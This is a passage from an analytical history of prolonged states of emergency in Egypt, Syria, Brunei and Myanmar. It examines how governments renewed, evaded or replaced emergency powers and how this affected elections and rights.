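In 2005 Egypt held its first presidential election with more than one candidate. Mubarak promised to replace the emergency with counterterrorism legislation, and he won easily.

A committee began drafting the new law in March 2006. When parliament renewed the emergency that April, Prime Minister Ahmed Nazif said it would have to last until the law was ready. By then the government had also postponed municipal elections by two years.

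In March 2007 the government held a hurried referendum on the constitution. The new Article 179 waived protections against arbitrary arrest, searches and surveillance in cases that the government classed as terrorism, so that the law replacing the emergency law could include such powers. Martin Scheinin, a UN special rapporteur who visited in 2009, warned that Article 179 and the planned law together would create a permanent legal state of emergency, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt rejects UN criticism of emergency law*.

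When it stood for election to the UN Human Rights Council in 2007, the government again pledged to lift the emergency once the new law was complete. That year the minister for parliamentary affairs, Mufid Shehab, said the emergency would end in 2008 even if the law was not ready, according to the news report *Egypt extends state of emergency by two* (2008). In December the drafting committee told Human Rights Watch that its text was nearly complete, but in May 2008 Nazif told parliament that there had not been time to prepare it.

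After 2005, the government could justify keeping the emergency by saying that terrorists were still a threat or that the replacement law was unfinished. Others could dispute the first claim with evidence, but the government controlled the drafting of the law. Hafez Abu Saada, who led the Egyptian Organization for Human Rights, called the wait for the new law "a way of fooling people" because Egypt had had an anti-terrorism law since 1992 (Hands Off Cain, *Egypt extends state of emergency by two years*).

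The government never published a draft of the counterterrorism law for anyone to debate. The delay could be read more charitably, because such laws are hard to write well and human rights groups, which were worried about this one, wanted a long public debate on it. But when the third renewal came in May 2010, Joe Stork of Human Rights Watch said, "No law takes four years to draft."

In the 2010 renewal, the government made a concession by limiting the emergency to terrorism and drug cases and giving up its powers to censor the press, monitor communications and confiscate property. It kept its powers to arrest, search and detain. Thirteen Egyptian organisations pointed out in a statement from the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies (2010) that the government had told the UN six months earlier that it already used the emergency only against terrorism and drugs. The new limit therefore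 changed nothing, unless the earlier claim was false, in which case there was little reason to trust the new limit. Lawyers also told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had not been using the powers they gave up, because other laws let them censor publications.

The same organisations noted that the extension would run until 31 May 2012 and so cover the elections of 2010 and the presidential election due in 2011. They expected the extension to shape a "transfer of power", whether to Mubarak's family, the military or a party.

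### The military council, 2011 and 2012

Mass protests forced Mubarak out on 11 February 2011. Ending the emergency had been one of the protesters' main demands. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a group of senior officers, took power and said it would govern for six months or until Egypt had elected a parliament and a president. The officers also promised to lift the emergency once the streets were clear, according to *Emergency law in Egypt*, an online encyclopedia entry. Neither commitment had a firm date. The officers could stay past six months if the elections had not finished, and protests for civilian rule gave them a reason to keep the emergency.

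The six months ran out in August 2011. On 9 September a crowd broke into the Israeli embassy in Cairo, and three people died and more than 1,000 were injured in the clashes that followed. The next day the council widened the emergency beyond terrorism and drugs to include offences such as blocking roads, spreading false rumours and interfering with work. Common Dreams' *30 Years of Emergency Law in Egypt, and Counting* (2011) quoted Philip Luther of Amnesty International, who called the change "the most serious erosion of human rights" since Mubarak's fall. In October prosecutors sent 76 people to an emergency court over the embassy attack.

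In January 2012 the council's head, Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi, restricted the emergency to cases of "thuggery". Human Rights Watch (2012) thought this restriction was as meaningless as Mubarak's, because the interior ministry did not have to show a judge any evidence that a detainee was a thug. In December police had arrested a 55-year-old man for possessing beer, which is not a crime in Egypt. A prosecutor ordered his release the same day. Six days later the ministry issued an emergency detention order, and he was still in prison at the end of May.

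By then Human Rights Watch knew of 188 emergency detainees, compared with 5,000 two years earlier. The Associated Press reported that the restrictions had eased significantly under the council (*After 30 years, Egypt's notorious emergency law expires*, The Times of Israel, 2012). This was true of emergency detention, but the officers also dealt with their opponents by prosecuting thousands of people in military courts, which did not need a state of emergency.

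The emergency ended on 31 May 2012, the expiry date set in Mubarak's last renewal. Extending it would have required a vote in parliament, where the Brotherhood, now dominant, had said it would refuse. Neil Hicks of Human Rights First (2012) added that a fight over renewal might have hurt Ahmed Shafik, the military's preferred candidate, in the coming presidential run-off. Throughout Mubarak's presidency, an emergency lapsed by law without parliament's approval, but this rule did not stop a government until a freer election had produced a parliament willing to withhold that approval.

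The council quickly regained some of the power it had lost. On 13 June the justice ministry gave military police and military intelligence the power to arrest civilians. *Egypt's unbreakable curse*, an academic study of emergency rule under successive Egyptian governments, treats this as a revival of the powers that had just lapsed. On 14 June the constitutional court dissolved the new parliament. An administrative court suspended the arrest decree later that month. On 30 June the council handed the presidency to the Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi, more than sixteen months after promising to govern for six months.

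After the expiry, Egypt went more than fourteen months without a nationwide emergency. In *The state of emergency in Egypt*, Auf (2018), an Egyptian judge, remembers that period as a time of unprecedented openness, when people could take part in politics without fear of arbitrary measures. Auf dates that openness from Mubarak's fall, so the uprising probably contributed more to it than the expiry did.

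On 2 June 2013, the constitutional court struck down the clause that had let presidents order arrests and searches without ordinary procedure. The case had begun in April 1993, and the interior ministry had kept detaining people under the clause for the twenty years the case was pending.

### Getting round a three-month limit, 2017 to 2021

The army removed Morsi in July 2013. On 14 August, as security forces broke up his supporters' sit-in at Rabaa al-Adawiya Square in Cairo, the new government declared an emergency that lasted about three months. The constitution Egypt adopted the following January had a much stricter rule. Article 154 limited an emergency to three months and allowed the government to renew it once, for another three, if two-thirds of parliament agreed.

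This rule should have prevented another emergency like Mubarak's, but in October 2014, after an attack killed 33 soldiers and police, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency in northern Sinai that remained in force until April 2017. He then declared one for the whole country, and parliament approved a renewal in July. When the six months ran out that October, the government let the emergency lapse, then issued a new declaration on 10 October that took effect on the 13th.

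*How a State of Emergency Became Egypt's New Normal* (2017), an article from the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, called the new declaration of emergency a clear violation of the spirit of the constitution and arguably of its letter. On 8 October, before the old emergency had ended, the government had given the emergency courts a long list of offences to try. Those courts can take new cases only during an emergency, so the government had evidently already decided to declare another. Salah Fawzi, who had helped to draft the constitution, defended the declaration by saying that the security threats still existed. Auf thought this might be legally sound, because the constitution forbids a second renewal but does not mention declaring a new emergency. Under Fawzi's argument, however, a government could keep declaring new emergencies for as long as it says the threat persists, so the time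 limit would not constrain it.

A new declaration was also easier to pass than a renewal, because it needed only a simple majority. The lower threshold made little difference in practice, since parliament approved Sisi's emergencies unanimously.

Mubarak had promised an anti-terrorism law, and his ministers said that the emergency would be unnecessary once Egypt had one. Sisi's government adopted such a law in 2015 but still declared a nationwide emergency two years later. In October 2017 the prime minister put offences under the law on the list for the emergency courts.

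The cycle of declaration, renewal, short gap and new declaration continued until 25 October 2021, when Sisi announced that he would not extend the emergency. The state security courts kept their pending cases under the old provision in Law 162. In December, one of these courts sentenced Alaa Abdel Fattah, a prominent activist from the 2011 uprising, to five years in prison with no right of appeal.

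Parliament also moved some emergency powers into ordinary law within weeks of the announcement. It amended the anti-terrorism law to let the president impose measures such as curfews, and it made permanent a 2014 law under which military courts try civilians for offences at public facilities guarded by the army. The 2014 law was meant to last two years, and parliament had already extended it by five.

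Zawia3's *Egypt After the State of Emergency*, an investigation of political prosecutions since the emergency ended, found that the authorities now bring vaguely worded charges in the regular courts and hold people in pretrial detention for long periods, instead of relying on administrative detention orders. These methods do not require a declared emergency with an expiry date and a vote in parliament.

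## Syria, 1963 to 2011: an emergency that never came up for renewal

On 8 March 1963 army officers seized power in Damascus for the Baath Party, an Arab nationalist and socialist movement, and declared a state of emergency the same day. It was to last "until further notice" (Almustafa, 2020, *أبرز الأوامر العسكرية مع "انقلاب 8 أذار" وأثرها في محن سورية الحالية*) and ended 17,576 days later, in 2011. Syria's government never had to ask anyone for an extension, whereas Mubarak's ministers in Egypt had to give parliament a reason, however thin, every two or three years.

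### A declaration that broke its own law

The government that the officers overthrew had issued an emergency law eleven weeks earlier, so they did not need to write one. Legislative Decree 51 of 22 December 1962 allowed an emergency in case of war, the threat of war, internal disturbances or a general disaster. A cabinet chaired by the president had to approve the emergency by a two-thirds majority and submit it to parliament at the first opportunity. According to *Human Rights Violations in Syria* (2005), which the World Organisation Against Torture prepared with a Syrian human rights group, whoever declared the emergency also had to state the reasons, the place and the period.

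Military Order No. 2, which declared the emergency, met none of these conditions. The officers' new ruling body, the National Council of the Revolutionary Command, issued it, and parliament never reviewed it. OMCT concluded that the emergency was illegal because the wrong authority had declared it. Legal Agenda, a Beirut-based legal research group, also considers it void, partly because the emergency powers contradicted rights in Syria's later constitution.

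The officers could have replied that a revolution makes its own rules. The council had taken over executive, legislative and judicial authority, according to ConstitutionNet, so the bodies that Decree 51 relied on no longer had any power. This defence weakened when Syria adopted a permanent constitution in 1973. Article 101 let the president declare and end emergencies "in the manner stated in the law", which still meant Decree 51, and by then there was a legislature, the People's Council, to review the declaration. Another article kept older laws in force until they were amended, which preserved the decree but arguably did not validate a declaration that had never complied with it.

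The argument had no practical effect because no Syrian institution was willing to rule on it. Legal Agenda describes the constitutional court as effectively absent, and OMCT cites a 2003 poll in which 97 percent of law students did not know it existed. The Syrian National Coalition's *Syrian Coalition Announces Military Law No. 2 of March 8, 1963 Null* (2015) reports that opposition leaders annulled Military Order No. 2, but by then the government had already lifted the emergency.

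### No date to organise around

Without a renewal date, the government never had to publish a reason, win a vote or say when it expected the danger to pass. Its opponents had no parliamentary session to protest against, so they protested on the anniversary of the emergency's declaration. On 8 March 2004 OMCT's Syrian partner, the Committees for the Defense of Democratic Liberties and Human Rights, held its first demonstration outside the People's Council. Five weeks later, after the group published its annual report, the authorities arrested its chairman, Aktham Naisse. They charged him with "opposing the objectives of the revolution", but a court dropped the charges in June 2005 under international pressure.

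The People's Council could have debated the emergency at any time, but OMCT reports that the security services in effect chose its members. When one deputy called for a review in March 2011, the others kept quiet and the Syrian media ignored the request, according to The National's *Syrian MP calls for review of harsh emergency laws*. A civil rights campaigner told the newspaper it was surprising that anyone had asked.

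The closest thing to a renewal debate took place at the United Nations. As a party to the Covenant, Syria had to report periodically to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose members could ask why the emergency was still in force. The Committee examined Syria's first report in August 1977. The second was due in 1984, but the government did not submit it until January 2000, and the Committee examined it in March 2001, more than 23 years after the first. At that hearing, one member asked about the prospects for ending the emergency. In a written reply the following year, the government asked how the Committee could call for that while Israel threatened the country.

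### The governor, the court and the party

The prime minister served as martial law governor, with the interior minister as deputy. They could issue written orders to detain people they thought dangerous, restrict movement, censor letters and newspapers, seize property and put companies under state control, all without a judge's approval. Anyone who disobeyed an order faced up to three years in prison. The Syrian government's *Second periodic report of States parties due in 1984* (2000) stressed that citizens could challenge these orders in the administrative courts and had sometimes won. Those rulings cancelled individual orders but left the state of emergency in force.

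In 1968 the government created the Supreme State Security Court to replace the special military courts that had tried security cases. It had two civilian judges and one military judge, and could try anyone, civilian or soldier, without following the ordinary rules of procedure. Defendants had no right of appeal. The president had to ratify each verdict, and the government told the UN that this was a better safeguard than an appeal. Human Rights Watch's *Far From Justice* (2009) cites lawyers who said that in practice the interior minister ratified the verdicts. The minister also signed the orders sending defendants to the court, so one official could both start a case and approve its outcome.

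Foreign diplomats began attending trials at the Supreme State Security Court in 2004. They described a room in a Damascus flat where the judge sat behind a desk, summarised the case and asked a few questions while the defence lawyers stayed silent. A trial usually had four sessions, often under half an hour each, but the court scheduled them so far apart that half the cases took three years or more from arrest to sentence. Human Rights Watch collected 237 cases decided between January 2007 and June 2008. At least 33 defendants said that security agents had tortured them into confessing, and the organisation knew of no case in which the court investigated such a claim.

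Permanent laws also protected the Baath Party, and ending the emergency would not have removed them. A 1979 law set a minimum of five years in prison for any act intended to stop the party from carrying out its functions, and the death penalty if the act involved violence. A decree from the 1960s made it a crime to oppose the aims of the revolution, and a 1980 law made membership of the Muslim Brotherhood a capital offence. These laws suggest that the emergency was one of several tools the government could use to stay in power, and perhaps not an essential one.

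### War with Israel and its uses at home

Syria's state of war with Israel was real. Israel had held the Golan Heights since capturing them in 1967, and the two countries had never made peace. In *Comments by the Government of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2002), the government asked the UN Committee whether anything could threaten the life of a nation more than the situation Israel was creating. The government had a case for strong military powers, at least near the front.

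The officers declared the emergency in 1963, four years before Israel took the Golan, so the war with Israel does not fully explain why it began. According to the United Nations' *Experts Express Concern about State of Emergency Posing a Threat*, Abboud Sarraj, the law dean who led Syria's delegation in 2001, linked the emergency to the 1963 revolution, whose "political enemies" he said had turned to violence. He also mentioned violence by the Muslim Brotherhood.

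The government further weakened its case with its own account of how it used the powers. Officials said they applied the emergency law mainly to murderers, saboteurs, armed robbers and drug smugglers, and detained them for no more than seven days. If so, most of these cases had little to do with Israel, and the ordinary police could have handled them. The government had also written in 2000 that the law was "virtually in abeyance", which made it hard to argue that the country needed it. Amnesty International, however, reported in 2004 that the authorities had used the emergency to detain thousands of suspected political opponents, some of them for more than twenty years without trial.

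The security court's cases also suggest that the main targets were inside Syria. Of the 237 defendants, the court described at least 106 as Salafis, followers of a strict form of Islam, and accused another 22 of belonging to the Muslim Brotherhood. It convicted at least 16 Kurdish activists and tried eight people for insulting the president. It sentenced one of the eight, 67-year-old Muhamad Walid al-Husseini, to three years because a security agent had overheard him in a Damascus café. However, Human Rights Watch found a handful of cases with evidence of explosives, firearms or specific plans.

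In 104 of these cases, prosecutors relied on an article of the penal code against weakening "national sentiment" or stirring up sectarian tensions "while Syria is at war or is expecting a war". As long as the conflict with Israel remained unresolved, they could use the article to prosecute speech as a security offence.

In its *Concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2005), the UN Human Rights Committee found no convincing explanation of how the suspended rights related to the conflict with Israel, and noted that Syria had never notified other states of any derogation. Sarraj had told the Committee in 2001 that there had never been a derogation. OMCT's Syrian partner suggested that an emergency justified by the fighting with Israel should apply only around the Golan. The government replied in *Comments by the Government of Syria on the concluding observations* (2006), which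 repeated much of its report from 2000 almost word for word and added a mention of two recent Israeli incursions.

### What the constitution promised

In Taiwan, lifting the emergency provisions meant restoring a constitution that provided for competitive elections. Syria's constitution of 1973 did not.

Syria restored its 1950 constitution after leaving its union with Egypt in 1961, and amended it the next year. After the Baath coup, the new rulers discarded it and issued a provisional constitution by decree in 1964. Further provisional texts followed before the permanent constitution of 1973, which guaranteed the presumption of innocence, private correspondence, free movement and free expression. The emergency restricted all of these. Article 8 made the Baath "the leading party in the society and the state", and the People's Council, which the party controlled, nominated the president.

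If the government had ended the emergency in 1974 and fully obeyed the constitution, the Baath would still have been in power. The emergency delayed the rights the constitution promised rather than a handover of power. Those rights could eventually have led to a handover, because people free to speak and organise could have campaigned against Article 8.

Many Syrians hoped for reform when Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father, Hafez, in 2000. In 2002 the government assured the UN that a proposed law on political parties would settle the Committee's concerns. A Baath congress in June 2005 left Article 8 in place and resolved to limit the emergency to activities that threatened state security, though the government had claimed five years earlier that it already did this.

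Assad finally decreed the party law in August 2011, during an uprising, according to Global Issues' *Syria's Assad Decrees Multi-Party System* (2011). It barred parties based on religion, tribe or region. The Constitute Project's *Syrian Arab Republic's Constitution of 2012* (2012) shows that a new Article 8 replaced the Baath Party's leading role with "political pluralism" and power won "through the ballot box". Assad remained president until rebels drove him out in December 2024.

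### Four decrees in April 2011

Large protests began in mid-March 2011, and ending the emergency was an early demand. Assad had a committee of lawyers study the question. On 19 April the cabinet approved ending it, hours after security forces had stormed a square that protesters were occupying in Homs, Syria's third-largest city. Parliament was not due to meet until 2 May, according to NDTV, but Assad ended the emergency by decree on 21 April, two days after the cabinet's approval.

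| Decree | What it changed | What remained or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | Ended the state of emergency | Security agents kept their immunity from prosecution |
| 53 | Abolished the Supreme State Security Court and sent its pending cases to ordinary courts | A new counterterrorism court followed in 2012 |
| 54 | Recognised a right to demonstrate | Organisers needed a permit from the interior ministry |
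| 55 | Let security forces hold suspects in certain crimes against the state for seven days instead of one | Detention could last up to 60 days, according to Legal Agenda |

The figures of seven and 60 days for Decree 55 are probably the initial detention period and the maximum with extensions. Syrian officials had earlier told the UN that seven days was also the limit for detention under the emergency. The government therefore put the emergency power, as it had described it to the UN, into ordinary law on the day it ended the emergency.

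Decree 54 required organisers to apply for a permit at least five days before a demonstration but gave the ministry a week to reply, according to the text in SANA's *Decrees on Ending State of Emergency, Abolishing SSSC* (2011), so a refusal could arrive after the planned date. If the ministry did not reply, the organisers could go ahead. The decree treated gatherings that broke its rules as riots. Assad had already told the cabinet that lifting the emergency would leave protesters with no reason to take to the streets.

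Syrian activists had counted at least 200 deaths by the time the decrees appeared, according to Human Rights Watch (2011). Security forces shot dead dozens more protesters the next day. A 1969 decree barred legal action against members of the General Intelligence Division for crimes committed on duty unless their director ordered the action, and Human Rights Watch knew of no such order. Assad had extended similar protection to other security forces in 2008.

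The security forces went on arresting and killing people after Assad lifted the emergency, which is some evidence for the rival view that it was only a label. But he lifted it during an uprising, when the government was fighting for survival, so we cannot tell from this case what would have happened if he had lifted it in 2001 or 2005.

### The law that replaced the emergency

The government restored the missing powers in July 2012. Law 19 defined terrorism as acts meant to cause public panic or damage the state, using weapons, explosives or "any other means". Legal Agenda argues that that phrase was loose enough to cover criticism of the government. The penalty increased if a terrorist group aimed to change the system of government. People could get hard labour for distributing leaflets or running a website that promoted terrorism. Another law stripped civil servants of their jobs and pensions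 if a court found they had given terrorists even "moral support".

A new Counter-Terrorism Court tried the cases. Its defendants included peaceful demonstrators and medical workers whom prosecutors accused of supporting or financing terrorism. Syrians for Truth and Justice's *The Legacy of Fayez al-Nouri* (2022), named after the longtime head of the security court, treats the old court as the foundation of the new one.

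By then Syria had armed groups to fight, including large numbers of foreign jihadists, and any government there would have needed some law against them. The official reason for exceptional powers changed accordingly. In UN Geneva's *Examen de la Syrie devant le Comité des droits de l'homme* (2024), Syria's ambassador described a war waged through armed terrorist groups that received money, logistical help and media support from other countries. Thirteen years after the emergency ended, a member of the UN Human Rights Committee still had to ask who appointed the counterterrorism judges and how long they served, according to the Committee's *Fourth periodic report of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024).

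### The transition after Assad

Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the rebels that overthrew Assad, became interim president and signed a constitutional declaration in March 2025. It set a five-year transition ending with a permanent constitution and elections. Syrians therefore have a date for the promised handover, March 2030, which the Baath never gave them. But the transition depends on finishing a constitution, and slow drafting could give the government a reason to stay longer.

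The declaration limits an emergency to three months. To declare one, the president needs the approval of a National Security Council and must consult the speaker of parliament and the head of the constitutional court. He cannot keep extending it without parliament's consent. On paper this reverses the 1963 arrangement, since an emergency now ends if nobody acts. But the president appoints the constitutional court's judges and a third of parliament, so the people meant to restrain him may owe him their positions.

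In October 2025 members of local electoral colleges, rather than the general public, chose most of the remaining deputies. The authorities postponed the process in Sweida and parts of the north-east, citing security.

Ahmad Qorbi, a public law expert who helped draft the declaration, has accused the executive of overstepping its powers. In Noon Post's *Is Syria's Constitutional Order Being Undermined?* (2026), he objected that al-Sharaa had launched a new national identity before a legislature could approve it. The symbols matter little, but a president who acts without parliament on them may also do so on more important decisions.

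In August 2026 Syrian courts gave their first verdicts on crimes of the Assad era. They sentenced Atef Najib, a security chief and cousin of Assad's, to death, along with seven people tried in absentia. A week later they sentenced another cousin, Wassim al-Assad, to death. Human Rights Watch welcomed the prosecutions in *Syria First Assad Era Verdicts a Test for Justice* (2026), but raised concerns about access to lawyers and fair trials and called for urgent legal reform. More than three years of the transition remain, and the government has not yet held a national vote in which the public could remove it.

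## Brunei since 1962: a two-year emergency renewed for more than sixty years

Unlike Syria's emergency, the one in Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on the north coast of Borneo, has a time limit: each declaration expires after two years. But the Sultan alone decides whether to issue another, and he and his father have done so since December 1962.

### An election, a revolt and a ban

Brunei was a British protectorate when Sultan Omar Ali Saifuddien proclaimed its constitution in 1959. The preamble, in Constitute Project's *Brunei Darussalam 1959 (rev. 2006)*, commits him "by progressive steps hereafter, to introduce further representative institutions" but gives no date. The first step was a Legislative Council of 33 members. Elected district councils would choose 16, the Sultan would appoint nine, and eight would sit by virtue of their office, leaving the elected members one seat short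 of a majority.

Voters elected the district councils on 30 August 1962. The Brunei People's Party, a left-wing nationalist movement that wanted full independence and opposed Brunei's proposed entry into the new federation of Malaysia, won 54 of the 55 seats. The one independent later joined it. The party was unopposed in 32 of those seats, but turnout was about 89 percent, and the party could expect to fill all 16 elected places on the Legislative Council. The government then postponed the Council's opening, although the emergency that later justified the delay had not yet begun.

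On 8 December about 4,000 rebels linked to the party rose up with Indonesian support. British and other Commonwealth troops had put down the main revolt by 17 December. Some 40 rebels and six people on the other side died, and the troops captured 3,400 rebels. The government banned the party on the second day of the revolt. On 12 December the Sultan proclaimed a state of emergency, and the Council never opened in the form the constitution had promised.

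An armed rising with foreign backing would justify an emergency by almost any test. The government could also have defended extending it for a few more years, because Indonesia's wider confrontation with Malaysia lasted until 1966. Later renewals are hard to justify. Brunei stayed out of Malaysia, which removed the rebels' main grievance, and became fully independent in 1984. By 2005 Yassin Affandi, the People's Party's secretary-general during the revolt, was leading a legal political party.

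### How Article 83 works

Article 83 lets the Sultan proclaim an emergency whenever "it appears to" him that a danger to the country's security or economic life is imminent, exists or has arisen. The danger may be war, external aggression or internal disturbance, "actual or threatened". This is a much lower bar than in the Siracusa Principles, under which neither economic difficulty alone nor the mere fear of danger justifies an emergency.

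A proclamation lasts no more than two years, but the same clause preserves the Sultan's right to issue another "at or before the end of that period". He can also end an emergency early. The article does not require him to put a proclamation to the Legislative Council, and under Article 84C he need not give reasons for his decisions.

During an emergency the Sultan may make "any Orders whatsoever which he considers desirable in the public interest". The article's examples include censorship, detention, deportation, forced labour, the seizure of property and the suspension of any written law. He can create tribunals and spend public money without the usual financial procedure. His orders take effect even if they contradict the constitution.

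The Council sees the orders at its next meeting and may resolve that one should cease to have effect. But the resolution repeals the order only if the Sultan assents.

The courts cannot intervene either, because under Article 84C judicial review "is and shall not be available in Brunei Darussalam". The article rules out challenges to anything the Sultan or his officials do, even on procedural grounds, and expressly bars habeas corpus. Detainees in Brunei therefore cannot obtain the kind of judicial release orders that Mubarak's police in Egypt had to get round. A special tribunal can interpret the constitution, but only the Sultan can refer questions to it, and he appoints its members.

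Article 83A retroactively validates every emergency proclamation from 12 December 1962 to 8 March 2004, made "every 2 years or thereabouts", and all the orders issued under them, even those inconsistent with the constitution. It also treats those orders as if the Legislative Council had approved them, although the Council had not met for the last twenty of those years. Even if the Sultan renewed the emergency late or failed to follow some other requirement, the proclamations and orders are still valid under this article.

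### Ordinary law by emergency order

Some of the orders have an obvious connection with security, but many do not. The *Emergency (Misuse of Drugs) (Amendment) Order, 1992*, reproduced by the United Nations (1994), changed the drug laws. The Brunei Darussalam Government Gazette's *Disaster Management Order, 2006* (2006) set up a national disaster council. The *Sustainability Fund Order, 2008* (2008) created public savings funds and boards to run them. In 2022 an order in the Brunei Darussalam Government Gazette brought businesses that exchange or store virtual assets under the anti-terrorism law.

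Brunei has used emergency powers to create even routine bodies such as a disaster council and a savings fund. Most governments would do this by passing an ordinary law, and since 2004 Brunei has again had a Legislative Council that could debate one. Emergency powers have become a regular way of making law there, which makes Brunei an unusually clear example of an entrenched emergency.

The emergency has also become awkward to end. Under Article 83A, orders made under proclamations issued after March 2004 lapse six months after the emergency ends. This keeps emergency law from long outliving the emergency, but it also means that the government would have to re-enact two decades of financial, administrative and criminal law or lose it. The obstacle is minor, because the Sultan could save the orders whenever he liked by amending the constitution by proclamation. He must first consult two councils,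 but he is free to ignore their advice.

### Is the emergency still in force?

The latest proclamation mentioned in the constitution is dated 8 March 2004. More recent emergency orders are evidence of later proclamations, because the Sultan can issue such orders only while an emergency is in force. On 28 February 2024, a minister presented the Legislative Council with a list of emergency orders approved under Article 83 in 2023 and 2024 (Brunei Legislative Council, 2024). The Council then moved on to the budget papers and a motion thanking the Sultan for his speech.

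CIVICUS Monitor's *Brunei* (2025), part of an international survey of civic freedoms, reported in August that the Sultan was still ruling under the emergency. If he has kept to the two-year cycle, another proclamation was due in early 2026. The emergency is therefore very probably still in force in late 2026, though this conclusion rests on the pattern of renewals, not the text of a new proclamation. Its end would be hard to miss because so much law would lapse six months later.

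### The seats that nobody has elected

Brunei last held a national election on 20 March 1965, while the emergency was in force and the People's Party was banned. The Sultan had announced the election in December 1963, and the government held it after talks with Britain. Most of the 36 candidates were independents, and three former members of the banned party won seats.

Omar Ali Saifuddien abdicated in 1967 in favour of his son, Hassanal Bolkiah, who still rules. In September 2004 Hassanal Bolkiah reopened the Legislative Council and signed constitutional amendments that provided for some elected members.

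| Plan | Elected seats | Other seats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 constitution | 16 of 33, chosen by elected district councils | 17 | The Council did not open after the 1962 vote |
| 1965 reform | 10 of 21, chosen directly by voters | 11 | One election, in March 1965 |
| 2004 amendments | Up to 15 of 45 | Up to 30 | No elected members so far |

The elected share fell from nearly half in the first two plans to at most a third in the latest. Even that share is not guaranteed, because the Sultan sets the exact number of district seats and can declare the Council properly constituted with none of them filled.

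The amendments also provide a substitute for elections. Until Brunei has election laws in force, the heads of villages, longhouses and sub-districts choose candidates from among themselves. A committee appointed by the Sultan recommends some of these candidates, and he appoints or rejects them. This gives local leaders a voice but lets the Council operate indefinitely without an election. All members, including any who are eventually elected, hold their seats for as long as the Sultan pleases.

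More than twenty years later, Brunei still has no elected representatives at national level, according to CIVICUS Monitor. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists 34 members of the Legislative Council, all appointed by the Sultan. The council met in March 2026 and again in August, when its sitting lasted at least six days (Brunei Legislative Council, 2026).

### The government's position

In two speeches printed in the Government of Brunei's *Constitutional Documents* (2013), the Sultan asked for patience and did not blame the emergency for the delay. On 25 September 2004 he told the new Council that any mistake would "invite risks which will take time to rectify", and that he would watch its work before deciding whether to add members. Four days later, after signing the amendments, he said the proposed system of representation needed "thorough research" and arrangements for selecting representatives,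 so that the process could be orderly and peaceful.

This was reasonable to say in 2004, when the country had not voted for almost forty years. It is less persuasive in 2026. The research has no deadline, and nobody outside the government can declare it finished. Sun Yat-sen's period of tutelage in China had a similar weakness, although Sun said it should last six years.

Ministers now describe the Council as a place for consultation and do not present it as a step towards anything else. In the March 2026 debates of the Brunei Legislative Council (2026), the religious affairs minister called it an "instrument of consultation" and praised the monarchy as attentive to its people's hardships. The second defence minister linked it to *syura*, the Islamic principle of consultation. On this view, Brunei already has a form of representation suited to its traditions, so leaving the elected seats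 empty breaks no promise. The Sultan's own constitution weakens this argument because it provides for those seats.

The Sultan opened that session himself. His address to the Brunei Legislative Council (2026) covered energy prices, public spending, small businesses and the deaths of two cyclists. He did not mention elections or the emergency, and the only threat to national security he named was corruption.

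Other governments reviewed Brunei's human rights record in November 2024 as part of the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review. They recommended that Brunei join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, consider setting up an independent human rights institution, and protect free expression, association and assembly in law. Brunei supported none of these recommendations when the Council adopted the review's outcome in March 2025. In June 2025, the UN human rights office wrote to the government about the limits on these freedoms that had followed the 1962 emergency.

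Brunei was entitled to refuse, because a state under review chooses which recommendations to accept. It has not joined the Covenant, so it does not have to report to the Covenant's monitoring committee. Syria had joined and therefore had to explain in writing why its emergency continued, even if the explanation was poor. Under Article 84C, Brunei's government has no duty to explain its emergency under domestic law either.

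### A limit that works as a calendar

Brunei's two-year limit is a sunset clause, which constrains a ruler only if somebody else can refuse the renewal. Opponents in Egypt could at least organise around the date the emergency was due to expire, whereas in Brunei that date only determines when the Sultan signs the next proclamation.

He is also the person with the most to gain from signing. The Government of Brunei's *Constitution of Brunei Darussalam* (2011) makes him prime minister and supreme commander of the armed forces, and his ministers answer only to him. According to *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, a commentary from the American research institute CSIS, he also remained defence and finance minister after a cabinet reshuffle in mid-2026, and two of his sons became ministers for the first time.

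The Sultan's hold on power may not depend on the emergency. Article 84 preserves his traditional power to make laws, and the bar on judicial review applies whether or not there is an emergency. If he let the current proclamation lapse, he would still control the cabinet, the Council's membership and the timing of any election. The case of Brunei therefore gives considerable support to the view that emergency rule can be a label for power held by other means. The emergency mostly adds convenience, since it lets him make law by order, override the constitution without first amending it and avoid taking a bill through the Council.

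### Do Bruneians accept it?

Defenders of the system can reply that many Bruneians are content with it. The country is peaceful and has not had another revolt like that of 1962, and its government has oil money to spend. In March 2026 one appointed Council member urged people to be grateful for a "stable, peaceful, secure and prosperous" country. It would also be condescending to assume that people who support a monarchy must have been frightened or bribed into it.

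It is very hard to tell how widespread that support is. The Council members who praise the Sultan owe him their seats. According to CIVICUS Monitor, the police may break up an unofficial gathering of five or more people if they think it likely to disturb the peace, and a group of more than ten must register. The government can close a newspaper without notice or explanation, and publishing seditious material carries up to three years in prison. Journalists commonly say they censor themselves. The absence of protest is therefore weak evidence of consent, though it doesn't indicate widespread opposition either.

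The 1962 election result is a poor guide to public opinion today. Voters strongly supported a party that opposed the government, but the main issue was whether to join Malaysia, and most of those voters are now dead. Approval of the Sultan doesn't establish support for the emergency either, because a loyal subject might well prefer that he govern by ordinary law.

An election under the 2004 amendments would help show how much support the monarchy has. Even if critics won all 15 elected seats, they would be outnumbered two to one in a full Council, and the Sultan could dismiss them. If support is as broad as ministers believe, an election would risk very little. The Sultan may sincerely think that campaigning would divide the country, as his 2004 warnings about discord suggest. But while he leaves the seats unelected, neither he nor his critics can know how many Bruneians agree with him.

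## Myanmar, 2021 to 2026: an election promised and repeatedly postponed

Myanmar's army gave a timetable for elections almost at once, unlike Brunei's government, which has never said when voters will fill the elected seats in its legislature. After seizing power on 1 February 2021, the army said it would rule for a year and then hold elections, according to The Diplomat (2023). Voting began on 28 December 2025, after seven extensions of the emergency, and the general who had led the coup became president.

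### The army's emergency clauses

The army drafted the 2008 constitution and kept a quarter of the seats in parliament for its appointees. Under section 417 (Constitute Project, *Myanmar 2008*, 2008), the president may declare a nationwide emergency if someone tries to take over the country's sovereignty by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means". He must first consult the National Defence and Security Council, a body of senior officials and generals. The emergency lasts one year. Parliament stops work, and the president transfers all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief.

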